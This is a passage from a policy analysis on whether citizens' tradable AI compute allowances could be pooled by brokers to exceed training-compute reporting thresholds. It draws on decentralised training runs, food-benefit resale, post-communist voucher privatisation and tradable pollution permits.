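Donated shares are the other special case. A project that receives them doesn't pay for the shares, so it only has to keep the cost of collecting them below $2.95 an hour. It could do that even if each share were a thousandth of a chip and cost $10 to collect. Altman's cancer researchers would therefore have a better chance of assembling a large pool than most commercial brokers.

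The value of not being identified is harder to estimate. It is worth nothing to an honest developer, who has to file the same report either way. It could be worth a lot to a developer who means to avoid reporting, and even more to a buyer whom cloud companies have to turn away, such as a Chinese company affected by the November chip rule. Such a buyer can't get the market price of $2.95, so the right comparison is the price of other illegal sources.

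Even then, pooling is a poor way to hide a training run, because an offer that has to reach 80,000 people is practically public, and any of them can report it. Small shares raise the cost of collecting and require the broker to tell more people about the arrangement. A scheme with large shares, or one that let people sign away many years at a time, would be much more attractive to a buyer who wants to avoid detection.

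Brokers who only want cheap computing can also find easier suppliers than individuals. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* describes brokers who already connect buyers and sellers of chip capacity. Some of the sellers are AI start-ups that rented more servers than they now need. One start-up with a few thousand spare chips can supply as much capacity as several hundred thousand people with a hundredth of a chip each.

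### Can scattered shares work as one machine?

The location of the chips matters a great deal for training, but the arithmetic so far has simply added up chip-hours. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips work through a batch of data, make a small improvement to the model and share the update with all the other chips before starting again. They do this several times a second, for billions of updates. Very fast cables carry this traffic inside a data centre, and a home internet connection is thousands of times slower.

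Shares in the form of data-centre hours can avoid the problem, provided the issuer cooperates. The hosts would probably be the companies that already own most AI compute. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. If each person holds a hundredth of a chip's time, a hundred people's shares add up to one useful chip only if somebody coordinates their hours. A training run needs thousands of those chips in the same cluster, at the same time, with permission to exchange data. The issuer or its cloud company would have to arrange all of this, and would therefore see one large job running on its own machines. If it gave each holder a separate slice of time and did not let the slices communicate, the hours would be nearly useless for large-scale training, even if holders could sell them freely.

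Hardware is harder to use for training when it is spread across many places. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between two kinds of decentralised training, one in which a large company spreads a run over several of its own clusters and one in which a community trains a model together over the internet. The company version is feasible. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a run using 10 gigawatts of electricity across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects developers to build bigger single sites first. Such a run would not need personal entitlements. The community version resembles pooling more closely, but it is much smaller.

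| Run | Model and training text | Who took part | Training compute | Compared with the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14 approved sites with 112 H100s | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 1/170 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | Up to 20 participants at a time, open to anyone | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 1/21 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics chips | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 1/390 |

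The compute figures come from the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

Covenant-72B is the most impressive of these. Anyone could join or leave the training run without approval, and a blockchain (a shared public ledger) coordinated the participants and rewarded them for useful work (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally and released in 2023. Strangers who pool their compute for payment can therefore produce a working model, though one about three years behind conventionally trained models.

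The participants were hardly ordinary citizens, however, since each was supposed to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Renting eight costs about $1,800 a day at late November prices. The system also had to check the quality of strangers' work. On average, 24 participants submitted work in each round, and the system used the work of only 17. The organisers counted at least 70 participants over the whole run but could not give an exact number, because they tracked accounts on the blockchain and an account can change hands. A pool's organiser may therefore not know who is in it.

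Pluralis-8B, the model described in *Agora* (2026), is much closer to a pool of personal hardware. The system divides the model among the participants, so no one's machine has to hold all of it and people with consumer graphics chips can join. Over 40 days, 330 contributors and a few machines run by the organisers did about as much computing as 19 H100s would have. At that rate, reaching the EU threshold in 40 days would take nearly 130,000 contributors, and California's would take ten times as many. This assumes that a network of that size would run as smoothly as one of 330, which is unlikely.

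At the end of 2025, before Covenant-72B was finished, the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The compute used in internet runs was growing about 20 times a year, against 5 times for the frontier, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that they will. It thinks the technical obstacles look surmountable, but it doesn't expect these projects to gather enough chips this decade.

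A universal entitlement to hardware might ease that shortage by giving chips to people who could lend them. Volunteers have already lent computing power on a large scale through Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins for medical research. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. Epoch AI points out that 100 days at that rate would come to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold and a fifth of California's. The comparison makes AI training on volunteers' computers look easier than it would be, because each Folding@home computer could work on its own piece of the protein problem without waiting for the others.

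Spreading a run over many sites also wastes compute. Epoch AI reports that, with one widely used method, going from one site to eight harms the model as much as cutting the compute by a third. A rough extrapolation suggests that a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute to produce an equally good model, so a broker with scattered hardware would need six times as many holders. This waste helps regulators, because the thresholds count operations whether or not they do much to improve the model. At a sixfold penalty, a scattered run that reached 10^25 FLOP would produce a model about as capable as a normal run of 1.7 × 10^24, so the law would apply well before the model became as capable as those the threshold was meant to catch.

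None of this rules out a large training run by a determined developer. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a 2026 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that recent advances could allow frontier-scale training on dispersed hardware outside the reach of registration and monitoring rules, so governments need ways to detect it. But such a developer would choose the machines and their locations, while a broker dealing in personal hardware would have to use whatever machines and internet connections the holders had at home.

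## Do people sell benefits they are given in kind?

A broker can pool only the shares that people are willing to part with, and nobody has yet had a compute share to sell. But governments have given people food, housing and vouchers for decades, and some recipients sell them. Economists have a fairly simple explanation of when selling is worthwhile.

### When a benefit is worth selling

Suppose, for simplicity, that a household spends $400 a month on food whatever its income. A $250 food voucher would not change what it eats. It would buy $250 of groceries with the voucher and $150 with cash, which frees $250 of its own money for rent or shoes. The voucher is therefore worth as much to the household as $250 in cash. Selling it to a neighbour for 50 cents on the dollar would lose the household $125, because it would collect $125 and then need $250 to replace the food.

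If the voucher is instead worth $600, the first $400 works as before, but the last $200 buys food the household doesn't particularly want and might value at only 20 cents on the dollar, or $40. If a buyer pays 50 cents on the dollar, or $100, the household is $60 better off and the buyer gets groceries at half price. People gain by selling the part of a benefit that exceeds what they would have bought anyway, and they will accept a steep discount because that part is worth so little to them.

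*Transfers in Cash and In Kind* (Currie and Gahvari, 2007), a survey of the research, shows the same result with a diagram. People who would buy more than the benefit provides are equally happy with the benefit or its value in cash, while those who would buy less prefer the cash. American food stamps mostly work like cash, because families typically receive less in stamps than they spend on food. A study by Hoynes and Schanzenbach, which the survey cites, found that people spend the same share of an extra dollar on food whether it arrives as stamps or as money. Another, by Whitmore, found that stamps lead some households to buy more food than they otherwise would, often things like soft drinks. These households could sell the stamps they would not otherwise spend on food.

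Most people with a compute share would be in the same position as the household with the $600 voucher. Someone with a hundredth of an H100 gets about 88 hours a year. If she needs only a tenth of them, the other 79 are worth nothing to her, since she can't save them, but they would sell for $233 at the rental price of late November 2026. She gains from any offer worth more than the trouble of accepting it, and half price would bring her $116 a year. Leaving her the tenth she needs would make little difference to a broker, who would need about 890,000 people instead of 800,000 to reach California's threshold in a year.

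The one-tenth figure is only a guess. Someone whose software agents used the whole allowance would have no more reason to sell than the family with the $250 voucher.

Currie and Gahvari assume throughout that recipients can't resell, because otherwise the benefit is "for all practical purposes, the same as cash". In their numerical example, a poor person has an income of 100, and richer taxpayers care how much he consumes of some good, such as food, which costs 1 a unit. The best arrangement in the example is to give him 125 units of the good and let him spend his own 100 on everything else. If he got 125 in cash instead, he would spend 112.5 on the good and 112.5 on everything else. If he gets the good but can resell it at full price, he sells 12.5 units and spends the money on other things, which leaves him with the same split as the cash would.

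Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, defend in-kind benefits on different grounds, as a way to put off people who don't need them. In one example, the government pays $5,000 to people who report an income of $1,000, but some of them are hiding another $9,000. If it replaces $2,000 of the cash with basic housing worth $2,000, honest recipients lose nothing, because they would have rented that sort of housing anyway. The cheats, who live somewhere better, have little use for it. The method requires "restrictions to prevent resale", since a cheat who could sublet the housing for $1,900 would lose only $100.

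A universal compute entitlement doesn't need to deter ineligible people from claiming it, because everyone qualifies. The remaining reason to provide it in kind is to get people to use AI, and unrestricted resale defeats that purpose for anyone whose share is more than they need.

### Food benefits in the United States

The largest body of evidence on resale comes from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps. In fiscal 2024 it cost more than $100 billion and served 41.7 million people in an average month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). Recipients get a payment card they can use to buy eligible food at about 261,000 approved shops. Selling the benefit is illegal, and officials call it trafficking.

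In a typical case, a shopkeeper charges $100 to a customer's food stamp card without selling any groceries, gives the customer $50 in cash, and collects $100 from the government. Fifty cents on the dollar was the common price, according to *Food Stamp Trafficking* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. An undercover investigator put the New York price at about 70 cents, and in a few places shopkeepers paid the full dollar as a favour.

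The discount reflects more than how little people value food they didn't choose. A family that sells at 50 cents on the dollar may have more food than it wants, or it may need money that day for something the card can't buy. The shopkeeper's half also has to cover the risk of losing the right to accept SNAP. Competing buyers in a legal market would presumably pay more. Still, some people will give up half the value of a benefit to get cash, so it would not be surprising if a small compute share sold at a 39% discount, as in the earlier calculation.

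Most people don't sell them. The Agriculture Department's latest estimate is that shops exchanged 1.6% of food-stamp benefits for cash in 2015–17, or $1.0 billion a year (Wilson, 2021, *The Extent of Trafficking in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*). An older, looser definition, which counts any shop permanently barred from the programme for any reason, gives 2.0%, or $1.3 billion.

Small shops take about 15% of SNAP spending but account for 99% of the resale under the newer definition. The estimated resale rate is 19% of benefits at small groceries, 13% at convenience stores and zero at supermarkets.

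Since nobody records these sales, Wilson uses data on shops that had already aroused suspicion through undercover visits or odd patterns in the card records. Wilson calculates what share of these shops were buying benefits, then reweights the results by type of shop, ownership, local poverty, urbanisation and SNAP sales to make the sample more like all shops. To estimate the dollar value of the benefits sold, Wilson assumes that they made up 90% of SNAP takings at small shops caught buying them and 40% at large ones.

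GAO's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2018) traced the 90% and 40% figures to conversations with investigators in the 1990s. The investigators disagreed about the right figures but generally thought these were too high, and the department has not checked them since. Small shops make up nearly the whole total, so if the true figure for them were 45% instead of 90%, the national estimate would fall by roughly half, to about 0.8%.

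The estimate could also be too low. For 2012–14, the department's headline figure was $1 billion a year, but GAO found that estimates in the report's own appendices ranged from $960 million to $4.7 billion. The range reflects different assumptions, such as that some of the shops investigators had cleared were buying benefits after all. At $4.7 billion, the rate would have been about 6.5%. A random sample of shops would help settle the question, but the department estimated that it would cost between $11.5 million and $38 million, compared with $67,000 for the existing method, and decided it wasn't feasible.

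Even a perfect survey of shops would miss some sales of benefits, because when a recipient lends her card to a neighbour for cash, the neighbour's purchase looks ordinary. GAO's 2006 report describes recipients doing this outside stores. *In Digital Age, Government Fails to Trace Food Stamp Fraud Online* (Bolar, 2014) reports a later GAO finding that people offered benefits on Craigslist and social media, where states were poorly equipped to detect it. The 1.6% is therefore better evidence about dishonest shops than about how many people are willing to sell.

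There is no newer estimate. GAO reported that the department had postponed its next study to 2026 and that, as of July 2025, officials were still deciding when it would take place. Meanwhile, fraud in SNAP has become a political issue. *Trump vows to fight 'fraud' in SNAP benefits for 42 million Americans* (Mulvihill, 2025) covered the president's promises in December 2025 to fight it.

The numbers in that argument often measure different things. States reported $68 million in established fraud claims in fiscal 2023, or 0.06% of benefits, according to Route Fifty's *Agriculture focuses on SNAP fraud* (2025). That total covers only the fraud that states established, and it includes people who lied to qualify as well as people who sold their benefits. SNAP's payment error rate was far higher, at 10.93% in fiscal 2024, but it mostly reflects honest mistakes by states and households.

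Benefits are also stolen, without the holder's consent. Criminals took $470 million in SNAP benefits in 2025 by copying recipients' cards, which still use magnetic stripes, according to Hager (2026), in *Scammers Are Stealing Millions From Food Stamp Recipients*. More than 990,000 households lost an average of about $475 each. (The figures come from Propel, a company with an app for SNAP users, because the government has stopped tracking the crime.) A compute scheme with weak logins could have the same problem, and a ban on sales would do nothing to stop it.

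The true rate of resale through shops is probably a few percent at most. Even at 6.5%, families spent more than nine-tenths of the benefits on food, as the theory predicts when most families' benefits are smaller than their food bills.

### What changed when coupons became cards

SNAP used to pay in paper coupons, which anyone could spend. A 1996 law required states to switch to electronic cards, and the last state finished in fiscal 2004. The department's estimates cover the years before and after the switch.

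| Period | Share of benefits exchanged for cash |
|---|---|
| 1993 | 3.8% |
| 1996–98 | 3.5% |
| 1999–2002 | 2.5% |
| 2002–05 | 1.0% |
| 2006–08 | 1.0% |
| 2009–11 | 1.3% |
| 2012–14 | 1.5% |
| 2015–17 | 2.0% (1.6% under the newer definition) |

The cards appear to have cut resale by almost three-quarters, though the effect then partly wore off. The fall is less certain than the later rise because the department added less suspicious shops to its sample for 2002–05, which GAO noted could have lowered the result by itself. The method has stayed much the same since then. Wilson points out that convenience stores grew from 38% to 49% of approved shops during the rise, but four data points are too few to show that this caused it.

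The switch from coupons to cards more clearly changed who bought the benefits. Middlemen used to wait outside welfare offices and housing projects and buy coupons in bulk. The coupons might pass through several middlemen, each taking a cut, before a shopkeeper redeemed them. Every card transaction needs a personal code and a shop's card machine, and Agriculture Department field officials told GAO that this had largely put the middlemen out of business. Shopkeepers continued to buy benefits, but mostly from people they knew in the neighbourhood.

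The cards also left a record of each transaction, and by 2006 the department could search six months of these records, about 500 million transactions. Its software flagged shops whose takings were unusual for their type of shop. In fiscal 2005, the department permanently barred 841 shops, more than half of them in cases built mainly on such records.

For compute, the disappearance of the middlemen matters more than the change in the rate. If every American had a hundredth of an H100, or 3.4 million chips in all, and sold 1.6% of that time, the share of SNAP benefits that is resold, buyers would get about 54,000 chip-years each year. That is enough for nearly seven training runs at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. But Wilson's estimate spreads SNAP resale over some 39,000 shops, which each bought an average of about $26,000 of benefits a year. Split among that many buyers, the compute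 would come to 1.4 chip-years each, while a training run at even the EU's lower threshold takes 800.

Even a resale rate low enough to be acceptable in a food programme would give a broker more than enough compute to cross a safety threshold, if the broker could collect it. Freely transferable tokens would work like food coupons, which passed from hand to hand until someone had a large stack. An allowance tied to a personal account would be closer to a benefit card. The comparison suggests that tying allowances to accounts would not stop people from selling them, but could make it much harder for any one buyer to collect a large amount.

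### India's subsidised grain

India's Public Distribution System gives free rice or wheat to about 813.5 million people, and it loses a far larger share of its benefits than SNAP does. *Rationalising Public Distribution System in India*, from the Delhi research institute ICRIER, estimates that 28% of the grain did not reach the intended beneficiaries in 2022–23. That is about 20 million tonnes, or 25 kilograms for each person entitled to the grain.

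Estimated leakage for 2011–12 was 46% or 47%, depending on the source. In *Understanding Leakages in the Public Distribution System*, Drèze and Khera warn of some confusion about these estimates, since many states had already reduced their losses through reforms while the national figure stayed high. The food ministry disputes the newer estimate and calls the allegations of systemic waste "overstated", according to The Wire's *Union Food Ministry Challenges ICRIER Report on Significant Leakages Under PDS*. The Wire reports that some grain goes to hostels, welfare institutions and the armed forces, which the household survey doesn't cover, but ICRIER says it left those supplies out of the comparison.

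The method compares the grain that leaves government stores with the grain that households report consuming. Rations that families collected and then sold would probably add to the gap too, so the estimate can't show exactly who sold the grain. But according to Agro & Food Processing's *₹69,000 Crore in Subsidized Grains Leakages*, ICRIER describes grain that never arrived, and Ashok Gulati, one of its researchers, thinks it most likely went to the open market or abroad. A dealer or transporter who handles grain by the truckload is much better placed to send it there than a family with a few kilos of rice.

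From about 2016, the government put electronic point-of-sale machines in ration shops, and it has linked ration cards to Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. Losses fell between the two surveys, but the machines can't account for the whole drop because the state reforms started earlier. A fingerprint check confirms that the right person came to the shop, but a dealer can still hand over less than he records.

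The fingerprint check can also turn away honest people. If the scanner doesn't recognise a labourer's worn fingerprint, he may go home without his grain. If the government then sends that shop less grain, measured losses fall even though an eligible family has gone without. Reports of lower leakage should therefore also state how many eligible people the system turned away.

In a compute scheme, the counterpart of the ration dealer would be anyone who handles shares in bulk before the holders use them, such as a phone company that includes the allowance in its contracts. Such a dealer wouldn't have to persuade anyone to sell, because many people would never claim their share and few would complain about losing something they didn't know they had. If one company signed up 5 million Americans for a hundredth of a chip each, and a quarter of them never logged in, it would have 12,500 idle chip-years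 every year, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP. A single dishonest company could therefore gather more compute than thousands of corner-shop buyers combined.

### How far does food resemble compute?

SNAP recipients sell a small part of their benefits even though most of them have no surplus. Most holders of a generous compute share would have a large surplus, so the SNAP resale rate is a poor forecast for compute and is probably too low.

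Compute is also much easier to deliver than food. Food is heavy and some of it spoils, so a buyer has to be nearby, but an hour on a chip in Ohio is just as useful to a buyer in Oslo as to one nearby. SNAP resale became local once a sale needed a card and a shop's machine, whereas someone with compute in an online account could find a buyer anywhere.

However, SNAP recipients are poor, while a universal entitlement would go to everyone. Wilson estimates that shops exchanged 2.3% of benefits for cash in the poorest areas, compared with 0.5% in the least poor. A well-paid holder might not bother to sell an unused share for $22 a month, let alone $2. Most of a broker's sellers would probably be people to whom the money matters, so a pool would draw on much less than the whole population's surplus.

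The supplier of compute can also see more than the Agriculture Department can. SNAP's card records show how much a customer spent but not what she bought, so officials have to infer fake sales from payment patterns. A cloud company runs the job on its own machines and logs when it ran, how long it took and which account it belonged to. The company still would not see the private deal between the holder and the buyer, but it could notice if an account that had been idle for a year began running jobs around the clock.

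Finally, a shopkeeper who buys food benefits can always redeem them, because the government pays $100 for every $100 on the card, whatever happens to the price of food. Nobody would guarantee a compute broker a payment like that, so the broker has to use the computing or find someone else who wants it. When companies have servers they can't rent out, that may be difficult at any price high enough to make selling worth a holder's time.

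## When every citizen gets an equal tradable claim, who ends up controlling it?

Mass privatisation in the early 1990s is a closer precedent for a universal compute entitlement than food benefits are. Several former communist countries gave nearly every adult an equal claim on shares in state companies. In the Czech lands and in Russia, more than half of recipients had sold their claim or handed it to an investment fund within about two years.

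### Czechoslovakia: points for bidding

An adult in Czechoslovakia could buy a booklet of 1,000 points for about $34. The state would not exchange the points for cash, and people could use them only to bid for shares in state companies, of which there were 1,491 in the first wave. The government set a price in points for each company's shares. Over several rounds of bidding, it raised the price where people wanted more shares than there were and lowered it where they wanted fewer. Anyone who didn't want to choose companies could assign their points to an investment fund, which bid for them and gave them shares in the fund.

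Few people were interested in the funds at first, according to *Investment Privatization Funds, Banks and Corporate Governance in the Czech Republic* (Fitzsimmons, 2002). That changed when Harvard Capital and Consulting, a start-up with no link to the university, began an aggressive advertising campaign. Its founder, Viktor Kožený, promised people ten times the price of their booklet after a year and a day.

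By the end of the first wave, 264 Czech funds had registered and together controlled 72% of the points. The five largest had 38%. Banks or an insurer sponsored four of these, and the fifth was the Harvard fund. Citizens assigned their points in a preliminary round before the bidding, so the pooling took only a few months. In a Czech survey, *Participation in Voucher Privatization*, 57% of first-wave participants had given all their points to funds and 28% had given none.

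Ownership became more concentrated once the shares started trading, because many individuals preferred cash to a risky investment. By April 1996, about 15 funds owned two-thirds of all shares on the Prague exchange, according to IR Impact's *Governance Czech-Up* (1996). In *The emergence of large shareholders in mass privatized firms*, Grosfeld and Hashi (2005) followed 652 Czech companies and found that the largest owner's average stake rose from 38.8% in 1996 to 51.9% in 1999. By then, industrial companies and individual entrepreneurs were replacing the funds as the largest owners.

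The funds' investors did badly. The law limited a fund to 20% of any one company, but funds quickly got around this. Companies could list their shares without publishing a prospectus, and until 1998 an office in the finance ministry supervised the market. Some managers and large shareholders stripped companies of their assets, which Czechs called "tunnelling". A World Bank note on the Czech and Russian funds, *Investment Funds in Mass Privatization (1997)*, found that dividends had been extremely low and that funds had either failed to increase the value of their holdings or withheld the gains from investors. Kožený moved abroad, and in 2010 a Prague court convicted him in his absence of defrauding the Harvard funds' shareholders.

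### Russia: a voucher anyone could sell

From October 1992, Russia gave each of its roughly 150 million citizens a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, then about $40, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Quiet Start for Russia's Privatization*. Each paper voucher belonged to whoever held it. People could use it to bid for company shares, put it into a fund or sell it on the street.

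The street price was much lower than the face value. *Yeltsin's 'people's capitalism' scheme aids mafia* (Clarke, 1992) reports that in early November 1992 vouchers fetched a little over 4,000 roubles on the exchanges, while a handwritten notice outside a Moscow bread shop offered 1,000. Neighbours had torn off all the slips with the buyer's phone number. Anyone who sold to him probably got about a quarter of what the voucher would have fetched elsewhere in the city.

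The price later rose steeply, from about 4,000 roubles in early 1993 to 42,000 in June 1994, according to a World Bank volume edited by Lieberman and Nellis, *Russia* (1995). Much of the rise was inflation. At the exchange rates in the same volume, the price went from about $9 to $22. The rise was also erratic, with the price nearly reaching 50,000 roubles in March 1994 and then falling to 20,000 by 1 June, according to The Moscow Times' *The Voucher a Compromise That Worked*. People who sold early generally got the least, and they had little way of knowing that they would.

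In the World Bank volume, Andrei Volgin and Yuri Milner cite a survey from June 1994, the month the vouchers expired. It found that 30% of people had sold their voucher, 28% had exchanged it for shares in a fund and 18% for shares in a company. The remaining 24% had given it away or done nothing with it, according to The Moscow Times' *Poll Points to Apathy on Voucher*. *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation* reports that about 500 active funds collected a slightly smaller share of the vouchers themselves, 23.2%, and that the five largest funds held about 27% of those.

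Pooling took about 20 months. Fewer than ten small funds existed in 1992, and by mid-1994 there were more than 600. Some were frauds from the start. In February 1993, the sponsors of a St Petersburg fund disappeared with at least 300,000 vouchers. Many honest funds were too small to survive. Figures for how many failed are unreliable. Gateway to Russia's *How privatization changed the Soviet economy 30 years ago* states that only 136 of 646 funds ever paid a dividend and that the rest dissolved, but gives no source. The Moscow Times' *Voucher Funds Lost in Sell-Off Shuffle* reports that some surviving funds held nearly worthless shares and lived off short-term trading.

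Although the funds collected many of the vouchers, company insiders more often ended up in control. The funds' 23.2% of the vouchers bought only 5.7% of the privatised companies. They had to bid in open auctions, while managers and workers could buy shares in their own companies at much lower prices in closed auctions. Managers also used company money to buy shares, which was technically illegal. In Primorye, on Russia's Pacific coast, a corporation formed by local industrialists reported buying 20–25% of its member companies through voucher auctions.

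Vouchers don't explain all of the later concentration of ownership among the oligarchs. Medova and Tischenko (2006) point out in *Lawless Privatization?* that mass privatisation excluded the natural resource monopolies. The government sold large companies in oil, gas and metals between 1995 and 1998, after the vouchers had expired.

### How brokers gather small claims

A claim worth $20 or $30 is too small to justify much research. If studying the companies on offer takes $500 worth of somebody's time, it makes no sense for a person with one $34 booklet, but it costs a fund with 100,000 booklets only half a cent per booklet. The fund can therefore make better-informed bids than any of its members could alone, so handing over the points is sensible even for someone who knows only that the fund is large.

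The same lack of knowledge makes it hard to choose a good fund. Volgin and Milner found that Russian funds typically spent 3–10% of their assets on advertising. One offered a luxury Moscow apartment as a prize, and another claimed an honour from the King of Belgium. How often people heard the adverts on television or radio seemed to matter more than what the adverts promised. This favoured funds with large advertising budgets, whether or not they invested well.

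People who need money immediately have even less reason to do research. *Market with Vouchers and Investment Funds* describes a television documentary in Czechoslovakia that showed a firm buying voucher booklets for 350 crowns (about $12), mainly from Roma people. The privatisation minister called for a law to prevent such "frauds", which would also ban people from selling their shares for several years. The shares still went on the stock market as soon as the government distributed them.

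Brokers profit from scale. Volgin and Milner report that dealers in Russia made money by buying a few vouchers at a time and selling them to companies in large lots. Funds earned their income from fees, realistically 3–4% of assets a year according to another chapter of the same volume. On an average holding of $20, a fund would collect 60 to 80 cents per member each year. A fund with 5,000 members would collect at most $4,000 a year, too little to run an office, while one with a million members would collect at least $600,000. Several hundred of the Russian funds had started with between 1,000 and 10,000 members, and by 1994 many of them were merging with larger ones.

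Claims can reach a broker without being sold. Czechs could not legally cash in their points, yet funds collected about three times as large a share of the claims as in Russia, where anyone could sell. The gap narrows if the Russian figure includes the 30% who sold their vouchers. They and those who chose a fund made up 58% of the population, compared with the 72% of Czech points that went to funds. A compute scheme that banned sales but let people assign their share to a manager could end up with just as much pooling. The economist John Roemer's proposed coupons, which citizens could invest but never sell for cash, could also be pooled this way if a fund may invest them.

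### Was weak law to blame?

Czechoslovakia and Russia both privatised before they had proper securities laws, and that alone, rather than tradability, might explain the concentration of ownership. Small shareholders whom the law protects badly have good reason to sell to someone powerful enough to protect himself. An official evaluation by Russia's state auditor supports this view. *Анализ процессов приватизации государственной собственности в Российской Федерации за период 1993-2003 годы* (Accounts Chamber of the Russian Federation, 2004) concluded that mass privatisation had gone ahead without laws on joint-stock companies or the securities market, and that the lack of outside control had led to serious violations of ordinary shareholders' rights.

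Poland is a useful test because it started later and had stricter rules. The state created 15 National Investment Funds and gave them 60% of the shares in 512 companies. Each company had a lead fund, which held 33% and could not hold more until the company listed on the stock exchange or raised new capital. Outside firms managed most of the funds under contract, and listed companies had to meet strict disclosure requirements. Each adult could pay a nominal charge for a certificate exchangeable for one share in every fund. Between November 1995 and November 1996, more than 95% of the 27.8 million eligible people collected one.

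The certificates were freely tradable, and banks bought them from the beginning. *Secondary Privatization in Poland (Part II)* (Błaszczyk, Górzyński and colleagues, 2001) reports that the three largest private investors' combined stake in the funds rose from almost 7% in June 1998 to 42% in December 2000. Citizens had received about 85% of the funds' shares, but by the beginning of 2001 small investors held only 41%. Since 30–40% was enough to control a fund, a few large investors controlled all of them.

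The buyers mainly wanted management fees. Whoever controlled a fund could hire their own firm to manage it, and between 1997 and 2000 the fees, which were legal, came to as much as half the market value of the funds' assets. Control of one fund also made it cheaper to win another, because the first fund's money could buy shares in the second. Meanwhile, the combined price of one share in each fund fell by more than half, from 122.55 zlotys at the end of 1997 to 53.78 at the end of 2000.

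Ownership of the companies themselves also ended up similar in both countries. Grosfeld and Hashi found that the largest owner's average stake in the Polish companies rose from 33.9% in 1996 to 50.3% in 2000, close to the Czech figures. They see an indirect sign that law mattered, because Czech investors avoided increasing their stakes in unprofitable companies and Polish investors did not. But the company figures are a weaker test than the fund figures, because Poland had deliberately given every company a large owner at the start.

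| | Czech lands | Russia | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each person got | 1,000 bidding points | One voucher | One certificate for shares in 15 funds |
| Could people sell it? | No, but they could assign it to a fund | Yes | Yes |
| Who gathered the claims | Funds, with 72% of first-wave points | Funds, with 23% of vouchers; dealers bought many more | Three largest investors, with 42% of the funds' shares |
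| Time taken | A few months | About 20 months | About five years from the first certificates |

Poland's stricter rules clearly did not prevent concentration. They may have slowed it, although other differences between the schemes could explain the timing. Weak law explains the looting that followed in the other two countries better than it explains the pooling itself. But Poland did not test a limit on how many certificates one buyer could collect, because trade in them was unrestricted.

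### From company shares to chip-hours

Pooling on the Czech or Russian scale would give the largest brokers very large amounts of compute. Suppose again that every American had a hundredth of an H100, for a total of 3.4 million chips. If five brokers controlled 38% of them, like the five largest Czech funds, each would have about 258,000 chips on average, enough for 32 training runs a year at California's threshold. Russia's five largest funds held only about 6% of all vouchers, but with that share of the compute, each broker could still do an average of five such runs a year. A small broker with 10,000 members would have 100 chips, which in a year would provide an eighth of the compute needed for a run at the EU's threshold.

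Ownership limits would have to be much stricter than the ones these governments used. Russia barred any fund from collecting more than 5% of all vouchers, and fisheries often set similar limits on one owner's share of the catch quota. Such a limit may prevent a monopoly, but 5% of the American compute in this example would be 170,000 chip-years, enough for 21 training runs at California's threshold every year.

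There are good reasons to expect less pooling of compute. Governments wanted the funds to gather claims, because a company with 100,000 tiny shareholders has nobody to supervise its managers. The funds' legal purpose included controlling companies, and the Czech government encouraged people to set up funds. An issuer of compute worried about unreported training runs would presumably discourage brokers instead.

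A large investor also gains more from pooling votes than from pooling compute. An investor with 35% of a Polish fund's shares could control all of the fund's assets and choose who earned the management fees, while someone with 35% of a country's compute entitlements would control only 35% of the compute. Competition for controlling stakes drove much of the buying in Poland, but it would have no direct equivalent here unless the entitlements were company shares.

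The biggest difference is that privatisation gave people a lasting asset, while a compute share would expire and be replaced each month. A Russian fund that obtained a voucher once could exchange it for company shares and keep them for years. A compute broker would have to keep treating its members well, or they could give next month's share to someone else.

The Czech second wave offers limited evidence of what people do when they can choose again. The funds' share of the points fell from 72% to 64%, and the proportion of participants who gave them nothing rose from 28% to 39%. Fitzsimmons adds that the largest funds' hold on the points weakened somewhat. Still, most points went to funds again. Czech participants also had to make a fresh decision, whereas a compute holder who had signed up for automatic monthly transfers would stay in the pool by doing nothing.

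## What do tradable permits show about trade and concentration?

Governments have also used tradable claims to limit something harmful, and trade has a better record there than with privatisation vouchers. A tradable permit is a sellable right to use a limited quantity of something. *Regulatory Trading* (Weisbach, 2023) reports that such permits are common in pollution control and natural resources but rare elsewhere, apart from isolated cases such as taxi licences and airport landing slots. Whether trade weakens a limit depends mostly on whether the limit applies to a total or to the amount in one place.

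### The total and the largest share

Suppose ten power plants each have permits to emit 10 tons of a pollutant, for a cap of 100 tons. One plant buys all the permits of seven others, which shut down. It may now emit 80 tons and the two remaining plants may emit 10 each, so total emissions are still capped at 100 tons.

Suppose ten people each have 10 units of compute, and regulators want to know about any training run that uses more than 60. At first nobody has enough for such a run, but anyone who buys the shares of seven others can carry out a run of 80 units.

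| | Before the sales | After the sales |
|---|---|---|
| Total held by everyone | 100 | 100 |
| Largest amount held by one party | 10 | 80 |

A cap limits the total amount held by all holders. A sale moves part of that amount from one holder to another, so it cannot change the total. But a compute threshold depends on how much goes into a single run, and trade can raise the largest holding from one person's share to the whole total.

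A large holding does no harm until someone uses it. Anyone could open an account in the American sulphur dioxide programme, and a speculator with a million permits but no power plant emitted nothing. A compute broker with a million people's shares is in the same position until somebody starts a job. Both regulators care mainly about use, but only the pollution regulator could largely ignore how the permits reached the user.

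### Sulphur dioxide: a meter in the chimney

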